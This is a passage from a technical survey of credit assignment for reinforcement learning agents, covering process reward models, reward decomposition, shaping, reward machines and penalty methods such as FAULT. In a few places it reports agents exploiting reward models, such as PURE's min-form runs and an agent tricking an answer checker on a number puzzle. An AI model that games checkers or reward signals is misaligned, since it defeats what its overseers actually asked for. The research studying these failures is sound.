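LCA clearly leads on the smaller model. On the larger one, it does best on the two easier parts of the benchmark but trails PQM on the two harder ones, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, where it finds the first error in only 15% and 11% of wrong solutions.

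Labels from sampled continuations can also be wrong about a step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on such labels. The model gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and a high score to the false claim that 481 is prime.

The lead over ImplicitPRM may not come from pooling alone, because ImplicitPRM also calculates its step scores differently, from the ratio of two models' probabilities. A second experiment compares pooling with addition more directly, using the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and the same human-labelled solutions for both methods. Softmax pooling did better than averaging the prefix predictions, which for solutions of equal length is a sum divided by a constant. At α = 0.2, softmax pooling reached an F1 of 64.3, close to that of a model trained on every step label.

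The temperature α is hard to choose in practice. Jia and colleagues used step labels to find the best values, which were 1.0 on Math-Shepherd, 0.2 on the human-labelled data and 0.03 on a set of questions from many subjects. A designer who has only verdicts could not choose α this way, and the best value for one dataset may be poor for another.

Another test used the models to pick the best of 8, 32 or 64 attempts at each of 500 problems. Three different models wrote the attempts. On average, LCA's choices were correct 55.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for SCAN, 50.2% for a majority vote and 49.6% for ImplicitPRM. LCA's one-point lead over SCAN is small for 500 problems. The test also combined step scores differently from training. It multiplied the steps' chances of being correct for LCA and took the minimum for ImplicitPRM, which had been trained with a sum.

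The weakest-link assumption is only approximately true, since a model sometimes reaches the right answer through a wrong step. To test this, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in the human-labelled data with faulty ones still labelled correct. The F1 score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The assumption also fails when a model notices and corrects its own mistakes. Jia and colleagues suggest removing the retracted steps before scoring these solutions, but they did not test this.

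### Weights learned from the verdicts

Tang and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the rule. Their 2024 model, CoDeTr, predicts a verdict as

$$\hat V=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward r̂ at each step can depend on the steps before it, and the weight w on all the steps being judged. The weights come from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network decides which parts of its input to use. They always add up to the number of steps, so equal weights of 1 give an ordinary sum.

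This model can fit the two-bug verdict with rewards of 0.5 for fixing a bug and 0 for skipping it, by putting all the weight on a skipped bug whenever there is one. It can also fit the verdict by setting both weights to 1, giving the second fix a reward of 1 if the first is in place, and giving every other step 0. The verdicts alone don't determine which division of credit the model learns.

Tang and colleagues tested CoDeTr on five simulated movement tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. Instead of one verdict per episode, the learner received a score after every 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps. A formula calculated the score from hidden step rewards in one of three ways:

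- *SumSquare* added up the squares of the step rewards, keeping their signs.
- *SquareSum* added up the step rewards and squared the total, keeping its sign.
- *Max* gave the highest step rewards most of the weight, using the same softmax weighting as Jia and colleagues with a temperature of 1/3, and multiplied the result by the number of steps.

The table gives normalised scores on Ant, a four-legged walking robot, for delays of 25 to 200 steps. Randomized return decomposition is a method by Ren and colleagues. The Reward Bag Transformer, an earlier model by Tang and colleagues, adds up step rewards with equal weights.

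| Score given to the learner | Randomized return decomposition | Reward Bag Transformer | CoDeTr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| SumSquare | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SquareSum | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Max | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With a plain sum, CoDeTr did about as well as the better of the two additive methods, so its extra flexibility did little harm. Its learned weights stayed close to 1 under the sum and peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards under Max. On the other tasks, it did better than the additive methods in most cases, although every method did worse when delays were long.

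However, these results are weaker evidence against addition than they seem. SumSquare is an additive verdict, because the signed square of a step reward is also a step reward. The additive methods could have represented it exactly, so their poor results must have another cause, such as the difficulty of estimating more extreme values. SquareSum isn't additive, but it always rises with the plain sum, so the original step rewards would still rank every segment correctly. Max is the only one of the three that clearly requires a different rule. On Max, CoDeTr leads the Reward Bag Transformer by 0.06, which is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.08 and 0.11 over three trials.

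Many later methods for delayed rewards still use a sum. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) defines the total as a sum of step rewards. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the additive assumption and its regression loss as common practice. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) divides the reward each event receives among earlier events, in shares that must sum to that reward. The softmax pooling of Jia and colleagues is closer in form to CoDeTr, but it computes the weights from the step scores instead of learning them separately.

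### Reinforcement learning adds the scores again

A rule that predicts verdicts well does not automatically become the agent's goal. In the two-bug job, multiplying the step scores fits every verdict when each fix scores 1. But if the learner passes these scores to a standard algorithm as step rewards, the algorithm adds them, so a patch with one fix gets a total reward of 1 even though its verdict is 0. The agent therefore still prefers completing nine subtasks for certain to an 85% chance of completing all ten, although this time the fit has no error.

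The same problem affects CoDeTr. Tang and colleagues passed its step scores to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises a sum. The model was also given the whole segment when it was trained to predict the verdict, but only the last 100 steps when it scored a step for the agent. The rewards that the agent added up therefore did not have to equal the predicted verdict. Jia and colleagues did not train agents on their scores, and they warn that agents may learn to exploit such models. Agents in PURE's min-form runs did so when they were trained on step scores alone.

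One solution is to combine the step scores after the episode ends and give the agent a single reward. Several recent systems for language models do this by multiplying scores, although they define the scores separately instead of fitting them to verdicts. *StructReward* (2026) gives credit for matching the steps of a reference solution only if the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for its format.

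*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares multiplying two scores with adding them. One score comes from a program that checks the answer, and the other from a model trained to recognise human-like solutions. On a number puzzle where the agent could easily trick the checker, the sum still rewarded the tricks, while the product fell to zero once the model detected them. The choice made little difference on bug fixing.

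A single reward at the end brings back the problem of late feedback, and a product can make it worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistakes in agents' work. For failed runs, it multiplies the model's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong ones, so marking every step as correct scores 0. But until the model catches at least one real mistake, the product stays at 0 and gives GRPO no training signal. The paper therefore gives the product a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for correctly judging whether the whole run succeeded.

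The learner can also keep a reward at every step if it changes what the reward depends on. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, add a running summary of past scores to the state and reward each step with the change it makes in the objective. For a product, the summary h is the product so far, starting at 1:

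$$h_{t+1}=h_t\,\tilde r_t,\qquad r_t=h_{t+1}-h_t$$

Here r̃ is the step's original score and r is the reward the agent receives. In the two-bug job, the first skipped bug earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so the total is always the verdict minus 1. Completing nine of ten subtasks for certain earns −1, while an 85% chance of completing all ten earns −0.15 on average, so the agent correctly prefers the 85% chance. When the rule is a minimum, the summary is the lowest score so far, and a step that lowers it receives a penalty equal to the decrease.

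The agent also needs to see the summary. In an example from Nägele and colleagues, the goal is to maximise the lower of two rewards. The first is randomly 1 or −1, and the best second action depends on which it was. An agent that cannot see the first reward has to choose the same way in both cases.

Nägele and colleagues also trained agents on two larger tasks. In a simulated spacecraft landing, agents penalised for their maximum speed consistently balanced a low top speed with a good landing better than agents penalised for the sum of their squared speeds. In share trading, the objective was the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability. Agents trained on the exact ratio scored 13.3 on the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on an additive approximation, but the two did equally well on later years. The researchers knew the formula for the objective in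 both tasks. If a learner must first fit the step scores to verdicts, any errors in those scores also enter the running product.

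## Step rewards that depend on what has already happened

The running product of Nägele and colleagues is one case of a construction that works for every verdict. Write h_t for the history of an episode up to step t, and let Φ be a function that gives each history a number. The only requirements are that Φ is 0 before the first step and equals the verdict after the last one. Each step then earns the change in Φ:

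$$r_t=\Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1}),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\Phi(h_T)-\Phi(h_0)=V$$

When the step rewards are summed, the intermediate values of Φ cancel and only the verdict remains. The two-bug, database and date-format verdicts are not sums of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but all three are exact sums of step rewards that can also depend on the history. This construction applies the general solution of Bowling and colleagues to an overseer's verdict.

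### Why an outdated Φ does no harm

Between the start and the end, the designer can choose Φ freely. A natural choice is the chance of success given the episode so far, which is how *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a process reward. This chance depends on the policy that finishes the episode. After fixing the first bug, agent A has a 0.2 chance of acceptance and agent B has a 0.9 chance, because those are the rates at which they fix the second bug.

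| Patch | Verdict | Rewards for the two steps, Φ from agent A | Rewards for the two steps, Φ from agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes neither bug | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fixes only the first | 0 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| Fixes only the second | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fixes both | 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The totals match the verdicts in both columns, whereas the additive fit to B's data gave 0.72 to a patch with only the first fix. The old policy affects when the reward arrives, which may affect how fast the agent learns, but it doesn't change which policy has the highest total.

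This works only if each step's reward is the change in Φ. If the rewards are the probabilities themselves, a solution with ten steps at 0.9 gets a total of 9 whatever the verdict, and a longer solution with the same step probabilities gets more.

### How the distortion returns

Some designers clip negative rewards to zero. With B's Φ, a patch that fixes only the first bug then keeps its 0.9. Similarly, if a task has ten required subtasks and Φ comes from an agent that completes each with probability 0.9, a run that completes nine and skips the last earns 0.9. The bold approach from the earlier example has an 85% chance of completing all ten and otherwise completes none, so it averages 0.85. The agent again prefers to skip the last subtask, even though the engineer always rejects that run.

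Cutting an episode short has a similar effect. If a step limit ends the run after the first fix and the learner never sets Φ to the verdict, the agent keeps 0.9 for an unfinished patch. The designer has to treat such a run as finished, with a verdict of 0.

Discounting also breaks the cancellation, because it shrinks later losses more than earlier gains. Suppose the agent fixes the first bug, skips the second 60 steps later, and discounts each step by γ = 0.99. The early gain of 0.9 then exceeds the discounted late loss by 0.41. A step reward of γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}) restores the exact cancellation.

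The last way is to drop the history and give each state-action pair its average change in Φ. Suppose the old agent fixed the bugs independently at rates p₁ and p₂, and Φ is its chance of acceptance. Fixing the second bug raises Φ by 1 − p₂ if the first fix is in place and by 0 otherwise, for an average change of p₁(1 − p₂). Skipping it changes Φ by −p₁p₂ on average. The difference, p₁, is the credit for the second fix, and the same calculation gives the first fix a credit of p₂. The additive fit gives the same credits.

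### One flag for the first subtask

A step reward rarely has to depend on the whole history. In the two-bug job, it is enough to add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has fixed the first bug. The simplest exact reward is then 1 for fixing the second bug when the flag is on, and 0 for everything else.

This reward matches every verdict, but the agent receives nothing until the job is complete. A faithful decomposition therefore need not be dense, and the learner may get its signal no earlier than it would from the verdict.

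Other exact rewards are denser. The first fix can earn any amount c if the agent then earns 1 − c for fixing the second bug and −c for skipping it. A least-squares fit that includes the flag has zero error for every c. The small penalty λ selects the c that minimises c² + (1 − c)² + c², which is 1/3. The first fix therefore earns 1/3, fixing the second bug earns another 2/3, and skipping it earns −1/3. These values do not depend on the mix of patches, as long as the data contain both outcomes after a first fix.

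The flag also helps with the agent that never attempts the second bug before fixing the first. The additive fit to its data gave 1 to a patch with only the second fix. With the flag, fixing the second bug first is a separate step that never occurs in the data, so the penalty sets its reward to 0. That happens to be correct here, but it would be wrong if the engineer accepted either fix alone.

With ten subtasks in a fixed order, the state needs only one flag for "nothing skipped so far". If the agent can do them in any order, the state needs ten flags, with 1,024 combinations.

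### Reward machines for order and matching

A *reward machine* generalises such flags. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite-state machine that specifies a reward function. It has a few internal states and moves between them when certain events occur, with a reward for each move. Three internal states and an end state are enough for the database job:

| Machine state | If the agent backs up | If the agent converts |
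|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Move to "backed up", reward 0 | Move to "spoiled", reward 0 |
| Backed up | Stay, reward 0 | Finish, reward 1 |
| Spoiled | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

A backup followed by a conversion earns 1, and the other three two-step runs earn 0. The richer state described earlier for the date-format job is a small machine of the same kind.

The policy needs the same memory. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) notes that the task becomes Markovian once the agent's state includes the machine's state. An agent that sees the machine's state can always back up before converting. Without it, the agent can't exceed the earlier limit of 25%, even with this exact reward.

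Knowing the machine also lets a learner learn more from each step. If the agent converts the database before backing it up, the learner can look up what the same conversion would have earned in the "backed up" state, and train on that too. Toro Icarte and Klassen combine this counterfactual reasoning with automatic reward shaping and splitting a task into parts. They report that agents need less experience and reach better policies.

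A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but someone has to write it or learn it from data. Learning it from noisy verdicts is harder because an ordinary machine can represent only deterministic rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) therefore introduces a stochastic version. In one run of the paper's mining example, the ordinary machine outputs six zeros and then a 1, which shows how sparse exact rewards can be.

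### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping can make such rewards denser without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed it in 1999. As Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, it guarantees that the best policy stays the same by restricting the added reward to a difference of potentials, which are numbers assigned to states:

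$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent still receives the verdict separately. If Φ is 0 at the end of every episode, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Without discounting, the combined rewards equal the history-based rewards from the start of this section, except for that constant.

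This removes the gain from repeating a step. In the earlier example, the agent could make the first fix ten times and earn 5. Let Φ be 0.5 times the number of bugs currently fixed, without discounting. The first repair earns 0.5, and the next nine earn nothing because the number of fixed bugs does not change. Undoing the repair loses 0.5, so redoing it gives no net gain. If the agent submits the patch with the second bug still unfixed, Φ returns to 0 and the agent loses its 0.5. The state must show which bugs are fixed, because a potential based only on the name of the open file cannot track them.

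Shaping also corrects the earlier example with penalties of 0.1 and 0.6. Doing both subtasks now totals 0.3, and doing only the subtask with the 0.1 penalty totals −0.1, as in the engineer's accounting.

Lin and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original reward, and call it ineffective when feedback comes only at the end of an episode. How true this is depends on Φ. If Φ is 0 everywhere, shaping doesn't help the learner. But if Φ predicts the verdict well, most of the reward arrives early and the last step gets only a small correction, as when agent B's two fixes earn 0.9 and 0.1.

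### Differences of predicted scores in RUDDER

In most tasks the designer has no Φ to supply, so the learner has to estimate one. *RUDDER* (2018) trains an LSTM to predict the final score from each partial episode, and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) explains that this can concentrate reward on key steps because the expected score under an optimal policy changes mostly at those steps.

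The step rewards add up to the network's final prediction, apart from a starting constant, so their sum is exact only if that prediction is. When the verdict is available, the learner can correct the sum by adding the remaining error to the last step's reward. But the rewards were fitted partly to score thousands of practice runs without the engineer, and on those runs the final prediction replaces the verdict. If the network has never seen a patch with only the second fix and predicts 0.7 for it, the agent earns 0.7. An exact sum therefore requires a verdict on every training episode, or a model that predicts the missing verdicts correctly.

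*RUDDER* lists extra training time, difficulty with very long sequences and spurious rewards among its limitations. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) implements a version of RUDDER that starts training the LSTM only after more than 256 episodes. An engineer who gives 30 verdicts a day would need over eight days to judge that many episodes.

Step rewards can also be wrong even when their total is correct. Early and colleagues found that differences between successive predictions were often poor estimates of the true step rewards.

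### Differences of sub-trajectory scores in Diaster

Lin and colleagues propose Diaster, which cuts each episode in two at a random point. A recurrent network scores both parts and is trained so that the two scores add up to the episode's actual score. It also learns to score whole episodes. Each step's reward is the change in the network's score when that step is added to the partial episode, so it depends on the steps before it. These rewards sum to the network's score for the whole episode.

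A second network learns the average of these changes for each state and action, which removes the dependence on history, and the agent receives those averages as its rewards. Lin and colleagues prove that the averaged rewards still have the right expected total, up to fitting error, under the policy that produced the histories. The guarantee applies only to that policy, but the algorithm averages over a replay buffer of episodes from many past policies.

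In the two-bug job, averaging removes the benefit of using the history. If the old agent fixed the bugs independently, the trained networks assign a credit of p₂ to the first fix and p₁ to the second, as the additive fit does. A patch with only one fix can again receive a positive total.

Diaster nevertheless did well in tests on simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and one score at the end of each. It beat RUDDER on all seven tasks, and on most of them it learned faster than randomized return decomposition. When Lin and colleagues varied the number of cuts on four tasks, one or five cuts worked best. Making no cuts gave poor results, and so did cutting at every step, which is the additive fit. Every score in these tests was a sum of step rewards, so the additive form was correct, and the fit must have failed because it is hard to estimate.

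When Lin and colleagues used the history-dependent changes as rewards without averaging them, performance fell on all four tasks. They attribute the drop to rewards that vary with a history the agent cannot see. An agent without memory may therefore learn less well from the unaveraged reward, even though it is more faithful.

### Values that include the history

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) leaves the verdict undivided and conditions the value function on the history instead. In its setting, rewards arrive once per segment of several steps. An ordinary value function Q(s,a) takes only the current state and action as input, but the reward also depends on earlier steps in the segment. Different past policies reach the same state through different histories, so Q depends on which policies collected the data, much as fitted credit does.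 The paper also constructs a case in which Q misleads the learner even though its data come from the current policy, which is already optimal.

Their replacement takes the whole segment so far as its input. For a given policy, it has a single correct solution regardless of the mix of data, as long as the data include every possible partial segment. It needs no step rewards, so it can't go wrong by summing them. The drawback is the number of possible inputs, since an episode of 20 yes-or-no choices has 2,097,150 partial histories.

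For large problems, Han and colleagues split the value into one part for the history and one for the current step. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* reports that this method trains stably and outperforms earlier ones on simulated movement tasks, but its theoretical guarantees cover only the version that stores a separate value for each history.

The method also assumes that the past never changes which of two continuations is better. The date-format job violates this assumption because the best format for the second module depends on the first. A conjunctive verdict violates it too, since fixing the second bug is better than skipping it only if the first fix is in place. A score of 0.3 for either fix alone and 1 for both satisfies the assumption, even though it is not additive.

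### Implicit process rewards

Language models offer a decomposition that is exact by construction. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) scores a complete answer by comparing its probability under a trained model, π_θ, with its probability under a reference model. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the preceding text, so its logarithm is a sum:

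$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here y is the answer, y_{<t} is the text before token t, and β sets the scale. Training needs only a label for each answer, and each term on the right then serves as a step reward. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same formula to the actions of agents. It writes each reward as the difference between two successive values, which is again a change in Φ. The extra computation is running two language models on every answer.

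The terms always add up to the model's own score, but that score may differ from the verdict. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* had particular success with a cross-entropy loss, which treats the total as the log-odds that the answer is right. A 50% chance of being right then corresponds to a total of 0, a 99.9% chance to 6.9 and a 5% chance to −2.9. Suppose every answer from one policy has a 50% chance of being right, while a second policy's answers have a 99.9% chance two times in five and a 5% chance otherwise. The second policy has the higher average total, 1.0 against 0, although it is right only 43% of the time. Converting each partial total to a probability and rewarding each step by the change in that probability would avoid this.

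An exact sum doesn't make the terms good at finding errors either. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested an implicit model on ProcessBench, and the model's average was low whether each score covered the solution so far (23.8) or only the current step (25.4).

### Step penalties with a limit in FAULT

Another approach accepts that step credit may be wrong and limits how much it can count against the verdict. PURE partly did this by using checked answers for a tenth of its problems. If an agent maximises the verdict minus step penalties, and those penalties are capped at a total of B per episode, the best policy under this combined reward has an acceptance rate at most B below the highest possible. This is because any greater loss of acceptance would outweigh everything the agent could save in penalties.

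Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a limit of this kind in *My FAULT*, which trains language-model agents. After each run, the agent lists its errors from a fixed set of types and gives a step number and an exact quotation from that step for each. A program discards entries whose quotation does not match the text of the step.

The method then estimates how much each type of error matters. For run i, let x_i list the number of errors of each type per step, and let β hold one coefficient per type. Among several runs on the same task, the model gives the observed set of successes Y the probability

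$$\Pr(Y)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i\in Y}\beta\cdot x_i\big)}{\sum_{|\Gamma|=|Y|}\exp\big(\sum_{i\in\Gamma}\beta\cdot x_i\big)}$$

where Γ ranges over all sets of runs with the same number of successes. For example, suppose one of two runs succeeds, with an error rate of 0.1 against 0.3 in the other. If β is −6, the model gives a 77% chance that the run with fewer errors is the successful one. The fit chooses coefficients that make the observed successes likely. Negative coefficients become prices, and error types with positive ones cost nothing.

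The error weights determine a total penalty for each run, which the method divides among the steps with errors. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success earns 10 and failure 0, and the penalty can't exceed 9. Zhu and colleagues prove that any step of a successful run therefore scores at least 1 more than any step of a failed run, before other reward terms. However, a policy that succeeds more often can still rank below one that succeeds less often. If the learner maximised reward minus the total penalty, always succeeding with a penalty of 9 would average 1, while succeeding half the time with no penalty would average 5. The method lessens this risk by reducing the penalties to zero by the end of training.

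The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The two comparison methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned to diagnose errors. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing steps taken in similar situations.

| Task and measure | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success rate | 71.6% | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| WebShop, purchases that fully match the request | 66.4% | 68.0% | 71.5% |
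| Answering questions by search, average accuracy | 45.7% | 46.5% | 43.8% |

FAULT did best on the long household tasks and worst on the search tasks, which last at most four steps. On WebShop, a rival method, SEED, made fully matching purchases more often (74.2%), but FAULT had the higher graded score. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because they trained FAULT on the graded score, which gives credit for partial matches.

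The penalties also provide a signal when every attempt at a task fails. Zhu and colleagues found usable differences in 95% of ALFWorld groups with FAULT, compared with 41% with GRPO. In 82 of 300 failed runs, FAULT's largest penalty fell on the step that another language model judged decisive, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

The penalties are still regression coefficients, so they change with the policy. For example, one common error is searching places the agent has already checked. Its coefficient was positive at first, so it carried no penalty, but by the end of training it was the most negative of all, at about −6. By then, error types that initially carried no penalty made up 68% of the total penalty weight. Zhu and colleagues describe the penalties as associations with success, not as measures of the harm each error causes.

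It is unclear how much the updated prices or the limit contributed to the results. A version with fixed prices and no limit completed 89.6% of the 134 tasks, two fewer than the full version, and the limit affected 56 of 20,480 training episodes. Keeping the penalties at constant strength gave 79.1%, which suggests that fading them out matters more. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the versions differ in other ways.
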